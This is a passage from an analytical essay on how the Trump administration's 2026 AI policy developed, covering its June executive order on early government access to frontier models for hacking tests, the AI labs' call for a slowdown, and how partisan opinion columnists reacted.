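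That last hope mostly went unfulfilled. The British and American testers examined a Chinese model together, but the United States didn't sign Macron's call for AI safety in November. Its most visible new arrangement on AI incidents was with its rival, China.

Newton also thought some worry was justified. He reported that critics of the review plan feared the administration would use any licensing system to censor AI, by blocking the release of models whose answers it considered "woke", or to extract other favours from companies. He asked readers to imagine the Federal Communications Commission under Brendan Carr, its Trump-appointed chairman, but with power over AI.

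Vance's admirers had made the same complaint about Democrats in 2025, with the parties reversed. Both fears depend on a government being able to hold back a model and nobody outside being able to check why it did. A law could reduce the danger by listing the hazards officials may test for and requiring them to publish their reasons. Publishing reasons would be difficult when the tests concern hacking, since criminals might learn from a full explanation what to try.

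A government can also put pressure on a company without a licensing system. The White House was already objecting to Anthropic's plans for Mythos, and in June it used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to one of the company's models. Even if opponents of licensing defeated every bill, officials could still pressure developers informally in many ways. That may be worse than licensing, because a developer can challenge a formal refusal in court more easily than informal pressure such as a phone call.

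Newton disclosed at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The disclosure matters because the company benefits when people believe its model is extraordinarily powerful. But the column's main evidence is the behavior of the government, which was in court against Anthropic at the time.

The column goes too far in two places. Newton wrote that companies now faced rules "awfully similar" to those under Biden, but the new agreements were voluntary, while Biden's reporting duty was mandatory. He also concluded that the administration now saw that "all those AI safety concerns" were more than hand-wringing. The administration had accepted only that AI could hack, which was one of the concerns in February 2025, and not the one officials found most ridiculous.

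### What Trump signed

In May, Trump called off the signing of an order on testing, citing the American lead. That same week, law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson published *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which argues that the race with China is neither real nor worth running.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the text was almost the same as a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Two changes mattered to lobbyists. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, explains that the May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Trump's staff also added the commerce secretary,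 whose department includes CAISI, to the list of officials to consult.

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computers. It gave several agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian systems. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse, which companies could join voluntarily, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. The attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

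The part on frontier models has two steps. First, officials develop a classified way to measure how well a model can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Second, developers who want to take part can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. The thirty days end when those partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. The order states that this part does not authorize a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

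| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | They must report to the government | None, since taking part is voluntary |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those the NSA director considers advanced enough at hacking |
| Dangers named for testing | Biological weapons, hacking, influencing events, self-replication | Hacking |
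| What the government receives | Test results and details of security | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

In one respect Trump asked for more than Biden had, because officials who have the model can run their own tests, whereas a company that hands over its results decides which tests to run and how hard to try. Trump's way of choosing models is also more sensible in principle, because a cheaply trained model may still be dangerous. But a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would fall outside his framework. CAISI could still examine it if the developer had signed one of its separate agreements.

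The order does not contain the word "safety". It mentions "our global AI dominance" and attributes the administration's economic success to removing the previous government's restrictions. A reader who didn't know about Mythos might take it for an ordinary cybersecurity measure with an unusual section in the middle.

Two policy institutes were skeptical. Newton had written in May of the declining influence of the "accelerationists". A month later, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that they "still rule the roost". It described the interest in licensing as a brief flirtation, and thought the administration had wanted to show that it was doing something without regulating a booming industry. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, read the policy as an attempt to reconcile hostility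 to regulation with the knowledge that the government had to do something. It doubted that an administration that had gutted agencies and listened to outside interests could be trusted to oversee the risks.

CSIS's reading has held up better than Newton's, at least about who was winning inside the White House. The Washington Post's editorial board feared that the review would spread beyond cybersecurity, but as of August, the tests were still about hacking.

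### The companies ask to slow down

In September the argument changed again, when leaders of the main American laboratories called on Washington to regulate them and to slow development down. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Seven months earlier, Nonzero had described Altman and Amodei as united in wanting to go at full speed.

Trump answered several times in nine days. Mills (2026), in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, reported that on 13 September he called the feared disasters "things that won't happen" and estimated that the United States was about a year ahead of China. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, a report for the conservative site Townhall, emphasized Trump's faith in American leadership and free markets. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought Trump had made the debate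 over AI safety starkly personal. On 21 September, in remarks covered by Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), Trump promised that robots would not be attacking people any time soon.

He argued that the disasters wouldn't happen and that the race with China mattered more, but he needed only one of these arguments. If the disasters won't happen, the race has nothing to outweigh, and if the race matters more, he might still want to press on even if the disasters were fairly likely. Supporters could agree with either argument, which may be why the combination worked politically. Critics had more trouble because they had to answer both.

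The testing periods that people had fought over in the spring were 90, 30 and 14 days, or about a quarter, a twelfth and a twenty-sixth of the one-year lead Trump claimed. Even these fractions overstate how much of the lead would be lost, because a review before release need not delay research. A company can train its next model while the government examines the last one. If every model came out 30 days late, the lead would shrink by 30 days in total, not by 30 days per model. Trump's figure is more relevant to a slowdown in development itself, which the company leaders wanted, because the US could quickly lose a year's lead if China did not slow down too.

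### How opinion writers took the refusal

Gold, who covers technology for Semafor, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting American AI to accelerate while governments set no ground rules. There was good evidence for this. Xi Jinping was talking about safety, the heads of the laboratories wanted regulation, and, as Mills noted, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were going ahead with AI laws despite Trump's December 2025 order against such laws. But Gold was judging the politics, and the White House's isolation does not show that its policy was wrong, since a country in the lead should expect the countries behind it to recommend caution.

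Two writers defended Trump more or less outright. In the Washington Examiner, Tiana Lowe Doescher's *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (2026) reversed the "doomers'" fear that AI is too powerful. Of all the writers that autumn, she came closest to denying the risk they warn of, since calling one danger the "real" one implies that the other isn't. She also accused Democrats of marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the laboratories.

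In the Townhall column *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race*, Ossowski (2026) praised the president for choosing open competition over a slowdown that the leading companies wanted. The column treats the slowdown mainly as a threat to competition, so it neither refutes nor concedes the AI risk. It gives more weight to optimism and the benefits of a free market.

Both columns revive Vance's suspicion in Paris that companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves, and the evidence for it was stronger by September 2026 than when he spoke. Wildeford had objected in 2025 that the biggest companies mostly lobbied against regulation, but now the leading ones were publicly asking for it. A government-imposed slowdown that applied to every company could preserve their existing ranking, which would benefit the leader.

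If the suspicion is right, it is still hard to explain why the leaders would choose this way of protecting themselves. Telling the public that your product could kill everyone invites lawsuits, inspections and perhaps a ban. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could ask for expensive paperwork instead. As with Biden's reporting duty, it matters whether the burden would fall on the leaders or on newcomers, and Ossowski's label for the plan, a "paced" race, could describe either case.

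Peter Laffin's (2026) *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, also in the Washington Examiner, took the oddest and in some ways the most candid position. Laffin accepted that catastrophes were coming. He argued that regulating AI takes a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small". He backs the race less because it outweighs the risk than because he thinks it is the one thing the country can still do.

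His premise is plausible for some of what people call AI safety. Americans disagree deeply about what a chatbot should tell a teenager about sex or religion, and a regulator who tried to decide would probably anger half the country. The premise is much weaker for weapons. People who agree about almost nothing else can agree that a machine should not help a stranger spread a disease, and a country as divided as the United States still manages to regulate aircraft and nuclear power. Laffin's resigned attitude is also strange on its own terms. Whether a catastrophe stays small depends partly on preparation, such as whether hospitals and power companies have repaired the flaws that a model like Mythos can find. The June order, despite its limits, directed officials to help with those repairs, though it set aside no new money.

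Writers on the left assumed AI was dangerous and criticized the race to develop it. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive site Common Dreams, held that Trump was stuck in a "nationalistic" myth about a race to completion and had not begun to understand the global risks. It noted that he had called critics of unrestricted AI development "sick". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), credited to the site's staff, gave a less insulting explanation. It argued that once an administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

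These two explanations call for different responses. If Trump doesn't understand the risks, someone he trusts might explain them to him, much as his officials learned about hacking from Mythos. If he refuses to act because he believes the US must stay ahead, more evidence of danger might not help, because he would not want China to be the first to have any new ability that frightens people. His remark about things that won't happen supports Common Dreams's explanation, but his government's behaviour in the spring supports Truthdig's, since officials who had seen what Mythos could do still cut the period for government access from 90 days to 30.

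### What the public thought, and what a few columns can't tell

The opinion pieces divide almost exactly by their outlets' politics. Writers in the conservative Washington Examiner and Townhall sided with Trump or saw no alternative to his policy, while those in the left-wing Common Dreams and Truthdig did neither. This split might suggest that AI safety had become a party issue by the autumn of 2026.

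A handful of columns is weak support for that. A search for columns about a president's refusal will find the most opinionated writers in the most partisan outlets and miss the columnist who mentioned AI once in a piece about electricity prices. Even the Examiner was less uniform than it seems. In July it had published Oren Etzioni's complaint that Trump had only half a strategy, and a year before that it had published Michael Rosen's call for a "kill switch".

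To find out how common each view was, a researcher would have to choose a list of outlets and a range of dates in advance, collect every opinion piece on AI in them, and have at least two people classify each piece independently. Comparing 2025 with 2026 would require using the same list of outlets in both years. Otherwise a change in the writers sampled could look like a change in what writers believed. Newton's two reactions avoid this problem because they come from the same person, but he was alarmed both times, so they are little evidence of anyone changing sides.

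Columns are an even worse guide to the public. CSIS believed that the light-touch order put the administration "at odds with most of the country" before the midterm elections, because most Americans were sceptical of AI. Newton thought the government's sales pitch had failed. Neither point shows that voters wanted frontier models tested for dangerous abilities, since people can dislike AI because of a nearby data centre or a layoff at work and have no opinion on bioweapons.

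Almost everyone favours safety, so a simple question about it would not settle the matter either. A useful survey question would include a trade-off, such as whether people would accept a six-month delay in new models for testing if it let China catch up by six months. The answers would probably depend a good deal on whether the question mentioned China, which is one reason to be careful with any headline figure from either camp.

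### Humanity or national security?

Concern about AI safety returned twice in 2026. In the spring it was about national security, and the danger was that criminals or foreign governments would use AI to break into American computers. The NSA was in charge, and the remedy was to repair the computers and examine the models early. In the autumn the warning came from people who feared that the AI systems themselves could kill everyone and who wanted to slow their development.

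Trump's government accepted a good part of the first and none of the second. This was more consistent than it looked to people who had read Newton in May and were surprised in September. A president who believes that AI is a powerful weapon but will never act on its own will want to inspect it, keep it from his enemies and build more of it.

The writers who had recast safety as national strength in 2025 could fairly claim the June order as a success. They had expected officials to listen once the danger was linked to an enemy, and officials did. But Truthdig's point is uncomfortable for them. The belief that American strength must come first helped to justify testing when testing required little sacrifice, and later to justify refusing a slowdown. Campaigners who spent a year telling Republicans that AI was vital to national security were also giving them a reason to go faster.

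The appeal to humanity may have failed anyway. Trump rejected it when the heads of leading AI companies were making it, and they were about as favourable a set of messengers as possible. But it reached further than it had in 2025, when negotiators kept existential risk out of a diplomatic text. The subject was not finished, because conservative columnists now had to write about catastrophe in order to argue that the country should risk it.

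### Did the columns lead or follow?

The timing reflects poorly on the columnists, all of whom were responding to something that politicians or companies had already done. Newton and Bartholomeusz wrote within days of the first reports that the White House wanted to review models. In the autumn, Trump spoke on 13 September, and columns followed from Doescher on the 20th, Common Dreams on the 23rd, Gold on the 25th, Ossowski and Truthdig on 1 October, and Laffin on the 9th.

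Some writers had been early without leading. To lead, a column would have to call for a policy before officials wanted it and then help persuade them. Arbel and Tokson attacked the idea of a race in the same week that Trump used it to call off his order, with no visible effect. Newton's warning about negligence in February 2025 was a good one, but by his own account it was Mythos that changed the government's mind more than a year later.

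Parmy Olson has the best claim to have anticipated the policy. Her column after the Paris summit called for compulsory testing of new systems before release, more than fifteen months before Trump signed his order. Officials adopted early review of models, but they limited it to hacking and did not make it compulsory.
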